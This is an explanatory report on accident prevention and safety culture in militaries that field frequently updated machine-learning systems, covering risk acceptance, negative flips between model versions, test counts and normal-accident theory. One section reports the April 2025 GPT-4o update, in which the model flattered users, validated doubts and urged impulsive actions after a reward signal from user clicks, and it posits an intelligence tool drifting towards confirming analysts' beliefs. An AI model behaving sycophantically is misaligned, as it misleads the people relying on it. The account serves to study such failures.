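# Safety culture and accident prevention in armed forces that use frequently updated machine-learning systems

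## What do accident prevention and safety culture mean for a military that uses learning systems?

Accident prevention in armed forces means finding ways that military equipment could cause unintended harm, and removing or limiting them in advance. Such harm includes aircraft fires in flight, friendly fire and attacks on the wrong building. Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. Engineers developed most safety rules for equipment that changed little after delivery. Armed forces now also use machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data and whose models suppliers may replace every few weeks.

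An accident is an event that nobody intended. Whether autonomous weapons are lawful or moral is a separate subject. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, styled the Department of War since late 2025). Britain offers a contrast because a fatal accident led to an unusually frank public inquiry.

### Hazard, accident, risk

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the fire was in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, said the physical cause was leaking fuel coming into contact with an exposed hot pipe, in a speech that the Courts and Tribunals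 Judiciary published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is the Pentagon's main rulebook on accident prevention. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury, damage or loss, and a mishap, the US military's word for an accident, as an unplanned event that causes such harm. On the Nimrod, the hazard was that fuel could leak close to a pipe hot enough to ignite it, and the accident was the fire. Haddon-Cave traced the steps towards that fire back over 30 years, so a fleet can carry a hazard for a very long time without an accident, and a clean record is weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

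Risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Any accident that could kill someone falls into Catastrophic, the worst of the standard's four severity categories. Suppose an engineer had used this American scheme (the British have their own) to assess the risk of the Nimrod fire. The risk would have been Serious if the engineer judged the fire "remote", meaning unlikely but possible in the life of one aircraft, and Medium if the engineer judged it "improbable", generally less than one chance in a million. The rating for a potentially fatal accident therefore depends on the estimate of probability, and for a new kind of system there may be very little to base one on.

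The same document defines "acceptable" risk as whatever risk the official with the proper authority is willing to accept without further measures. Risk acceptance, the formal decision to field a system (give it to the units that will use it) with its remaining risk, is therefore a judgement that an official makes and signs.

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding hazards and reducing their risk over a system's whole life. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. System safety failed on the Nimrod aircraft. BAE Systems had written the Nimrod's safety case, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The inquiry found significant failures by both companies and by the Ministry of Defence.

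The discipline looks at machines, people and procedures together, which matters a good deal for AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A program that marks vehicles in drone video can perform exactly as it did in trials and still contribute to a mistaken attack if the crew takes a mark to mean "enemy" when it only means "vehicle". According to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, hazards from AI and autonomy fall under the standard's process like any others, so the Pentagon has no formal gap here, but the process is difficult to carry out.

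### Safety culture and Reason's five parts

Between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, British sailors polished the watertight doors of their warships until the doors no longer kept out water. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) uses the case to show how an organisation can drift into danger while everyone in it does well by its standards. Britain was not at war with a major power, steam had left crews without enough work, and a gleaming ship was the main way to earn promotion. The navy's rewards encouraged the polishing even though no admiral wanted leaky doors.

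Reason's account of a good safety culture has five parts. The informed culture is really the whole, and the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) treats the other four as its components:

- In an informed culture, the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe.
- In a reporting culture, people readily report problems, near misses and their own mistakes.
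- In a just culture, leaders punish recklessness but not honest error, and everyone knows where the line runs.
- In a flexible culture, people change their safety practices when the risks change.
- In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from safety information and act on them.

Knowledge of a learning system is hard to keep current. An operator who spent a year learning a model's weaknesses may know very little about the model that replaced it last week.

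A just culture can still assign blame, though people often mistake it for a promise of no blame. Reason describes three aircraft technicians who each miss a crack in a fuselage at night. The first had set up a work stand and bright lights, as the rules required. The second had walked underneath with a torch to save effort, and deserves discipline. The third had also used only a torch, but because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave. Reason puts the responsibility for this third case mainly on the employer, even though the technician broke the rules. All three made the same error, so an organisation that punishes by outcome will treat them alike, and the next technician who makes a mistake will keep quiet about it.

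Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, adds a questioning culture to this scheme's reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures in its *Manual of Air Safety*. In a questioning culture, people ask "what if?" and "why?" before an assumption causes harm. Haddon-Cave called it the vital fifth culture.

### What a machine-learning model is, and where militaries use one

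In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A radar program might flag any object that flies above a certain speed and below a certain height, and a reviewer can read that rule and challenge it. A machine-learning model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. To make a model that recognises tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures with labels such as "tank" or "lorry", and a training program adjusts the parameters bit by bit until the outputs match the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like.

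The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes three safety problems with modern neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which can number in the billions, so an auditor cannot judge whether the model is safe by reading the code. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. And when an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model may give a wrong answer with no sign of error.

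According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy covers combat, intelligence and support work such as logistics. Target recognition means picking out vehicles, ships or people in images. Decision support means gathering reports and sensor data and suggesting what deserves attention or action; the American Maven Smart System is the best-known example. In navigation, a model can estimate an aircraft's position by comparing camera images with a map when an enemy jams satellite signals. A small drone may combine all three functions, and the Pentagon has long had separate advice for drones, the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*.

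Office assistants are the most widespread use by far. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used its in-house portal for commercial chatbots, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from the same month. By comparison, Maven has a little over 100,000 users. An error in a memo is much less dangerous than a wrong label on a vehicle, but the boundary between office and operational use can shift. At the conference Harper covered, officials said they would extend the same commercial models to secret and top-secret networks.

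### Who decides what

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model that marks armoured vehicles in drone video. The company decides what data to train it on, how well it must perform before it ships, and later when to offer a new version. The programme manager, a government official, decides what the contract requires and how to divide time and money between new features, testing and repairs. Under the Department of Defense standard, the manager and the company must together document how they will handle hazards. But the sentence in the job definition that makes the manager accountable for credible reporting on cost, schedule and performance does not mention safety.

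A safety reviewer decides whether the list of hazards is complete and whether the measures against them are strong enough. The Military Aviation Authority wants people in such posts to be separate from those who fly the missions or run the budgets, with "a degree of beneficial tension" between them. Testers choose which conditions to try, such as snow, smoke, decoys or a dirty camera lens, and report what the model got right and wrong. An official of a specified rank then uses those results to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and a representative of the future users at an equivalent level must agree.

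Once the system reaches a unit, the commander decides whether to use it on a given mission and within what limits. For example, the commander might let it direct an analyst's attention but not propose targets. The operator decides, sometimes in seconds, whether to trust the box the system draws on the screen. Their decisions have the most immediate consequences, but they usually know the least about how the model was developed. They rely on the findings of everyone who handled the system before them, all of which concern one particular version.

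### Why a military is not an airline

Civil aviation is the usual model for safety culture, and much of it carries over to the military. Even airlines do not put safety above everything. The National Academies report acknowledges that an airline could be perfectly safe only by not flying, and that it has to make money to survive. But an airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, while a commander whose troops are under attack often has no such option. The American definition of system safety reflects this by limiting the pursuit of acceptable risk to what operational effectiveness, time and cost allow. The Military Aviation Authority argues that safety serves the mission, since a force that wrecks fewer aircraft has more of them to fight with. That is surely right over a year of flying, but it helps a commander less with a single urgent decision.

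Unlike an airline, a military also faces opponents who study its software and adapt to defeat it. An enemy can craft inputs that make a model fail, including changes to an image too slight for a person to notice. The National Academies committee on defence software adds that such inputs often work equally well on several models trained on different data. Replacing a model therefore does not guarantee a fix, and testing the new one against older attacks may overstate its reliability.

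Secrecy can also make it harder to learn from accidents. A unit may be unable to tell another unit, or even the supplier, how a classified system failed. Airline crews, by contrast, can file confidential reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and Reason credits its success partly to quick, usable feedback to the people who report. Reason's warning example is the Soviet nuclear industry before the Chernobyl explosion of 1986. The authorities withheld news of reactor accidents even from people in the industry who needed it, so for decades nobody could learn from them. Military secrecy usually has better reasons behind it, but its effect on learning can be much the same.

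Finally, delay can kill, since units waiting for a drone detector must face drones without it for as long as it is in review. The Pentagon's chief AI officer made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, when, as Graham reported, he responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. In *DOD's Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis by a US Air Force officer, Caspers (2020) warned of the opposite danger, that states afraid of falling behind might field immature weapons without sufficient safety controls and endanger their own troops and the public. Caspers wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, which makes the warning somewhat more credible. Both dangers are real. Because the danger of delay applies to every system in every year, it isn't enough to show that a particular review is too long. That judgment also requires an estimate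 of the harm the delay would cause and the problems the review is likely to catch.

### The version approved and the version in use

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon cleared ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Normally, people examine a product and then an official accepts its risk. The Department of Defense standard ties a system's risk when it enters service to "a specified hardware/software configuration", meaning the version they examined. Yet the January 2026 strategy pushes hard for replacing that version. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes its demand that vendors be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, as "a primary procurement criterion", and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First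 Agenda* (2026) describes monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy. An official's acceptance of risk may therefore refer to a model that testers examined in March, even though crews are using a different one by May because of retraining, replacement or another update.

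## In what ways does a learning system change after fielding, and what happens to its test results?

A system that testers examined in March can behave differently in May for five reasons. The developer may have retrained its model on new data, or the supplier may have replaced the model with a newer one. The model may have kept learning during use. Somebody may have changed the software or equipment around it. Or the battlefield may have changed while the system stayed the same. How far a commander can still rely on the March tests depends on which of these happened, and the unit may not know which.

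### Five kinds of change

Developers usually retrain a model because it has met something new. When an enemy brings out a new armoured vehicle, for example, they add labelled pictures of it to the training data and retrain the model. The programme manager will know about this if the contract requires notice. Retraining changes the model's parameters, and can produce a different model even when the data is identical. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, tells testers to allow for this. Earlier test scores therefore describe a model that is no longer in service. The pictures used in those tests are still useful because testers can run the new model on them, provided the developer has not trained on them in the meantime. To prevent that, the manual calls for an independent test set that developers never see.

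A supplier's newer model is usually a bigger change, and the customer knows less about it. The supplier may have altered the data, the design and the training method, and the customer may learn little more than the version number. Often the customer can't refuse the change. Companies that sell access to language models (models that produce text, like those behind ChatGPT) retire old versions on a published schedule, as Xu and Wu note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), and customers who don't move to a newer version lose the service. Suppliers may also change a model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which suggested such a change. One function is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same request differently from one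 minute to the next, and a customer would need to repeat the request many times to tell chance from a silent change. After a model is replaced, the customer can't rely on earlier test scores until somebody reruns the tests.

Very few AI systems learn from what they see in the field, though many people assume they do. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that developers fix the parameters of nearly all models, including the well-known language models, before deployment. If a force did field drones whose models kept learning, two initially identical drones could differ after a week over different terrain. Their version numbers would not show the change, and nobody would have decided on it. A test result would hold for an unknown time after the test. The Department of Defense manual requires testers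 to describe how such a system's behaviour changes as it learns, a task that lasts as long as the system keeps learning.

Engineers can also change what the system does without changing any of the model's parameters. A chatbot depends on its system prompt (standing instructions that the service adds to every user's request) and often on a search tool and a store of documents, while a target recogniser depends on its camera. A technician who replaces a broken camera with one that shows colours differently may not realise that the change matters, even though it alters every picture the model receives. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also affect what it does, and the manual tells testers to consider this. A new camera or prompt invalidates earlier tests of the whole system, though not tests of the model alone. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*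 (2026) therefore proposes that software automatically rerun a fixed set of old test cases after a major change to the prompts, search ranking or documents, just as it would after a change of model.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. The system itself has not changed, so no log records the shift, and an enemy who causes it on purpose may be the only one who knows. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, give the example of a targeting system that is tested on land in a temperate zone and then used at sea in the tropics or near deserts, where dust clouds that were rare in the trials are common. Shift also happens without an enemy. Kroll and Berzins report that the models hospitals use to predict sepsis, a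 dangerous complication of infection, lose accuracy over time within one hospital, perhaps because staff change, and transfer badly to others. Test results from March are still true of March conditions, but they cannot show whether conditions in May are similar enough for them to apply.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers cannot generalise from particular tests. The December 2024 manual tells operational testers to keep pace with the model's development. As issued, however, it excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, until test procedures for it mature. Most of the models subject to the Pentagon's 30-day target are therefore excluded.

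### A better average with 200 new mistakes

In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct one faulty rule without changing the rest. Kroll and Berzins point out that nobody can repair a learned model case by case. Its parameters work together on every input, so training that corrects the answer for one picture can change the answers for others. A case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong is called a negative flip.

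Take 10,000 test pictures. The old model gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,700, so accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. Suppose the new model has corrected 400 of the old model's 500 errors and added 200 errors of its own:

9,500 + 400 − 200 = 9,700

The new model makes 300 errors, and two-thirds of them are on pictures that the old model got right. Testers can't work out the number of these negative flips from the two accuracy scores, which are consistent with any number from zero (200 errors corrected, none added) to 300 (all 500 corrected, 300 added). To count the flips, testers have to keep the old model's answer to every picture and compare it with the new model's.

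How much the 200 flips matter depends on where they fall. Suppose 1,000 of the pictures show snow, the old model was right on 950 of those, and all 200 flips are among them, while all the corrections are elsewhere. The new model is then right on only 750 of the snow pictures. A brigade that moves north for the winter now has a model that is 75% accurate instead of 95%. The test report correctly shows that overall accuracy rose, so crews who learned to trust the old model in snow have no reason to stop. Kroll and Berzins describe the same masking with aircraft parts, where a model given mostly aeroplane parts could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well. They add that there is no natural way to divide a dataset. Somebody who knows the job has to name the groups that matter, such as snow, smoke and night, before testers can score them separately.

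*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, includes an easier first check, which is to measure the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. For a model that only answers "vehicle" or "no vehicle", that share in the example is 600 in 10,000, or 6%, three times the change in accuracy. The calculation doesn't require the right answers, so a unit could use its own unlabelled pictures. It doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors, but a person can review the 600 pictures on which the versions disagree. *RADE* also recommends testing every update on two sets of cases, a permanent one and a fresh one from changed conditions. The permanent set can reveal negative flips but is poor at revealing distribution shift because it never changes.

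### What researchers have measured between versions

Serious research on negative flips, the cases an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong, began in 2021. Yan and colleagues studied them in image recognition that year and Xie and colleagues in language processing, according to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). Much of the early work looked for ways to remove the flips through training. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the main methods are to train the new model partly to imitate the old one, to combine several models, or to keep the old model running and choose between the two answers case by case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when an update adds new categories,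 because these crowd the boundaries between existing ones. An armed force makes this kind of update when it adds a new enemy vehicle to its recogniser.

Customers of commercial language models can't retrain them and can only measure their performance. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu tested three successive OpenAI models on 900 questions covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. Because a model's answers to the same question vary, they asked each model every question 50 times, making 135,000 requests in total. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

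| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
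| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update, even those that raised the average score, made the answers to some questions reliably worse. The drop of 3.9 points in the last row shrank to 0.04 when Xu and Wu used a looser scoring rule that doesn't penalize differences in surface format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a program that has to read and plot them on a map might fail outright, so Xu and Wu count unreadable answers as wrong.

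These percentages probably overstate what a military would see on a task that its models nearly always get right. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since only those leave room for change. Repeating questions is harder to avoid. They cite earlier work on small open models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. A chatbot needs many runs per question, unlike an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture and so needs only one run per picture.

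A warning at the moment a flip happens would be useful. Sheng and Lu looked for one in six updates of small open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how much the two versions differed on the same request. No signal worked everywhere. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between versions helped more on harder mathematics and code. The signals performed worse in the condition closest to field use, where nobody knows which answers the old model had right. In that condition, on a large multiple-choice test, the confidence signal ranked a flip above a case that was not a flip only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

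The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear gain, which was 1.8 points on a coding test with at most 17 flips. That is too little evidence to base a safeguard on, and the method works only while the old model is still available.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testers can find a negative flip only if the case is in their test set. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update and withdrew it within days. None of its release tests had measured the update's main fault, sycophancy. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Outsiders can't check all of it, but it includes admissions that a company would have little reason to invent.

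GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. Training included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update changed how memory was handled, used fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal probably also encouraged flattery,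 because users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

The update then went through OpenAI's normal review. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. Expert testers tried the model by hand, and a small number of real users received it in a trial. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had not told its testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later called that "the wrong call".

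OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night its engineers changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The system had changed three times for users in less than a week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

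OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. Armed forces could adopt all of these measures, but they would find it harder to detect and reverse a bad update as quickly. Hundreds of millions of users exposed OpenAI's fault over a weekend, whereas a targeting aid may have a few hundred users and its mistakes may take months to come to light. OpenAI could also restore the old model centrally, which wouldn't work for copies on drones that are out of contact. The same fault could easily recur in military software. If a supplier trained an intelligence tool on analysts' ratings, the tool could drift towards confirming what analysts already suspected.

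### How many trials a new version needs

Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was common. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses is much harder to find, and simple arithmetic gives the number of tests needed to rule one out.

Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. By convention, they draw the line where the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

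(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

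If the supplier replaced the model every 30 days, testers would have to run 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000, and would finish on the day the model left service. A computer can run that many trials quickly on recorded pictures, but live trials are much slower. A team that manages 20 live trials a day completes 600 in 30 days and, if none fails, can claim a failure rate below 1 in 200. If the model stayed the same for twelve such periods, the team would have 7,200 trials and, if none failed, could claim a rate below 1 in 2,400. If the model changed every period, the team could claim only a rate below 1 in 200 for each of the twelve models.

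The rule assumes independent trials, but recorded pictures may not be independent. One minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 pictures, but if they all show the same tank from the same angle, they amount to little more than one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a cautious method for this situation. The trials must also resemble real use, so 30,000 pictures taken in summer can't support a claim about how the system performs in snow.

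### When old results may carry over

Testing every new version from scratch seems wasteful when engineers have good reason to think it is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much that belief should count when assessing the new system's reliability. Their typical example is a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown system with an improved one that does the same job in the same surroundings.

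In one of their examples, engineers are 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the most cautious estimate of its chance of failing is 11%. That looks absurdly high, but the calculation takes every doubt at its worst. The 10% chance that the new system is worse could mean that it always fails, and the 1% doubt about the old system adds most of the rest. Testing removes such extreme possibilities quickly. After 10 flawless demands the estimate is about 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is just over 0.1%. It never drops below 0.1%, however long the tests go on, because that was the limit of what the engineers claimed about the old system. (These figures are expected failure rates, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% limits from the rule of three.)

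Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting from beliefs about the old system's failure rate and then adding the new system's test results. This method seems cautious when engineers are certain that the new system is no worse, but it is too optimistic. An improvement may have turned a bad system into a mediocre one, which is more likely than a bad one to pass a round of tests by luck. In another of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 demands without a failure is about 26 failures per million demands, while this method would give about 9.

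Frequent replacement weakens both beliefs that the method relies on. Engineers must watch a system for a long time before they can be 99% sure of it, and after 600 flawless trials they can be that sure only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 130. Doubts about whether each new model is at least as good as the last also add up. If engineers are 90% sure of this at each of twelve updates, and the doubts are independent, they can be only 28% sure that none of the updates made things worse.

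*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on how to count tests after a failure has been repaired. They found that keeping both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. Even that assumption may be too optimistic if the supplier repairs a model by retraining it, since retraining can cause negative flips, which are errors on cases the model previously got right.

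A claim that a new model is "no worse" than the old one always depends on a particular mix of cases. In the example of the 10,000 pictures, the new model is better for a unit that encounters snow as often as it appears in the test set. For the brigade in the north, the new model is five times more likely to be wrong than the old one, and the old model's results in snow are not evidence of how the new one will perform there.

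## Why do complex military systems have accidents, and can they be avoided?

Most military accidents are probably avoidable, because somebody knew of the hazard beforehand or could have found it. Researchers disagree about whether the rest can be avoided, and whether any organisation can sustain the effort required. Their disagreement matters for machine-learning systems because it concerns failures that testing each part separately would not reveal.

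### Normal accidents and the false attack of 1979

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his later summary in *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

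Perrow traced such accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and there is little spare time, equipment or choice of method to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because a breach floods the valley but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class. Nuclear plants and missile-warning systems have both properties.

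Complex systems need local decisions, because only people close to the equipment can work out what an unusual combination of small faults means. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs central control too, because there is no time to confer and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. For example, a radar crew may notice that a track looks strange, while only headquarters knows which friendly aircraft are in the air. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict except to redesign the system and accept some inefficiency. He called an accident "normal" if the system's structure will sooner or later produce it, even if it is very rare.

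On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The system was complex because tests ran on the same computers that handled real warnings, and it was tightly coupled because links automatically passed NORAD's warnings to command centres in three countries.

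Officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites, which were working normally, had detected none. In a memo that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that "the systems worked as designed" and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Kimball (2019), however, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts than Kimball, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

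*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the failure preventable. By then NORAD had spent $16 million on a separate test site to keep simulated attacks off the live computers. This separation is a form of decoupling, one of the remedies Perrow recommends, so the case supports his explanation of why accidents happen more than his pessimism about preventing them.

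But other false alarms followed. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, traces one in June 1980 to a safety check. To make sure its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines.

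### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In 1984 three researchers from Berkeley began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they arranged to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task involved. The team had expected a steep hierarchy that followed written rules, and the crew's flexibility surprised them.

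Flexible authority is the main answer that high-reliability research offers to Perrow's dilemma. The chain of command holds in routine work, but when trouble appears, decisions pass to whoever knows most about it. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can stop operations without asking an officer. Several people watch each landing, so one person's mistake need not cause an accident. Training is continuous, partly because new sailors keep replacing those who leave. Crews also take small failures seriously. For example, they walk the deck in lines looking for loose bolts, which may wreck an engine if sucked in.

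The US Navy reports that it lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Good habits surely contributed, but the fleet also shrank, and the navy introduced angled decks and better landing aids. The totals can't show how much each factor mattered.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aircraft carriers are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because an officer can delay a landing or divert the plane. The researchers who studied carriers also visited in peacetime, when the captain could cancel flying in bad weather. If so, the carriers' safety record does not refute Perrow's theory. In war, other goals may outrank safety.

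Researchers also disagree about how much change carrier crews face. Rochlin and colleagues describe flight operations as having the least stable environment of anything their group studied, while Dulac and colleagues call that environment quite stable. Both descriptions can be true, because weather and schedules change by the hour while the catapults and arresting wires work much as they did last year.

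### Sagan's comparison on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces. These forces were a fair test of the more optimistic theory because leaders had every reason to care about safety, crews drilled constantly, and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Perrow, who was not a neutral judge because he had developed normal accident theory, Sagan found that the record fitted that theory better.

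Sagan argues that accidents happen partly because people in a large organisation can attend to only a little of what happens in it. Staff come and go, and a problem may never reach the person who could solve it. Another reason he gives is that units protect their own interests, so they may fail to learn from a near miss or learn the wrong lesson. He also argues that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact. NORAD's line-checking message is an example of this.

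People disagree about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in the same way. Brown trusted "human safeguards" to stop any future error. Sagan replied that circumstances had helped, because officers might have been more willing to believe their screens if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that morning or had been in a crisis with the United States.

The Senate investigators' figures support the optimists' case better than a list of frightening incidents would. From January 1979 to June 1980, the warning system generated 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers and another 147 about possible threats. Only four cases reached the next level, and none reached the highest, which would have included the president. A sensitive detector will produce many false signals, and here people filtered them out. Sagan's evidence that organisations learn badly is harder to dismiss. In 1985 GAO reported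 that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier false alarms, but that false events continued.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawk helicopters

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. An American radar plane was supposed to be controlling the aircraft in the area. The fighter pilots checked the helicopters electronically and flew past to look at them, but mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

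Scott Snook, an army officer who analysed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), explained it by "practical drift", the slow departure of practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. On most days the units barely affect one another and the rules seem a nuisance, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the adaptation becomes normal practice, but each unit assumes that the others still follow the rules. When the units suddenly depend on one another, their practices are no longer compatible.

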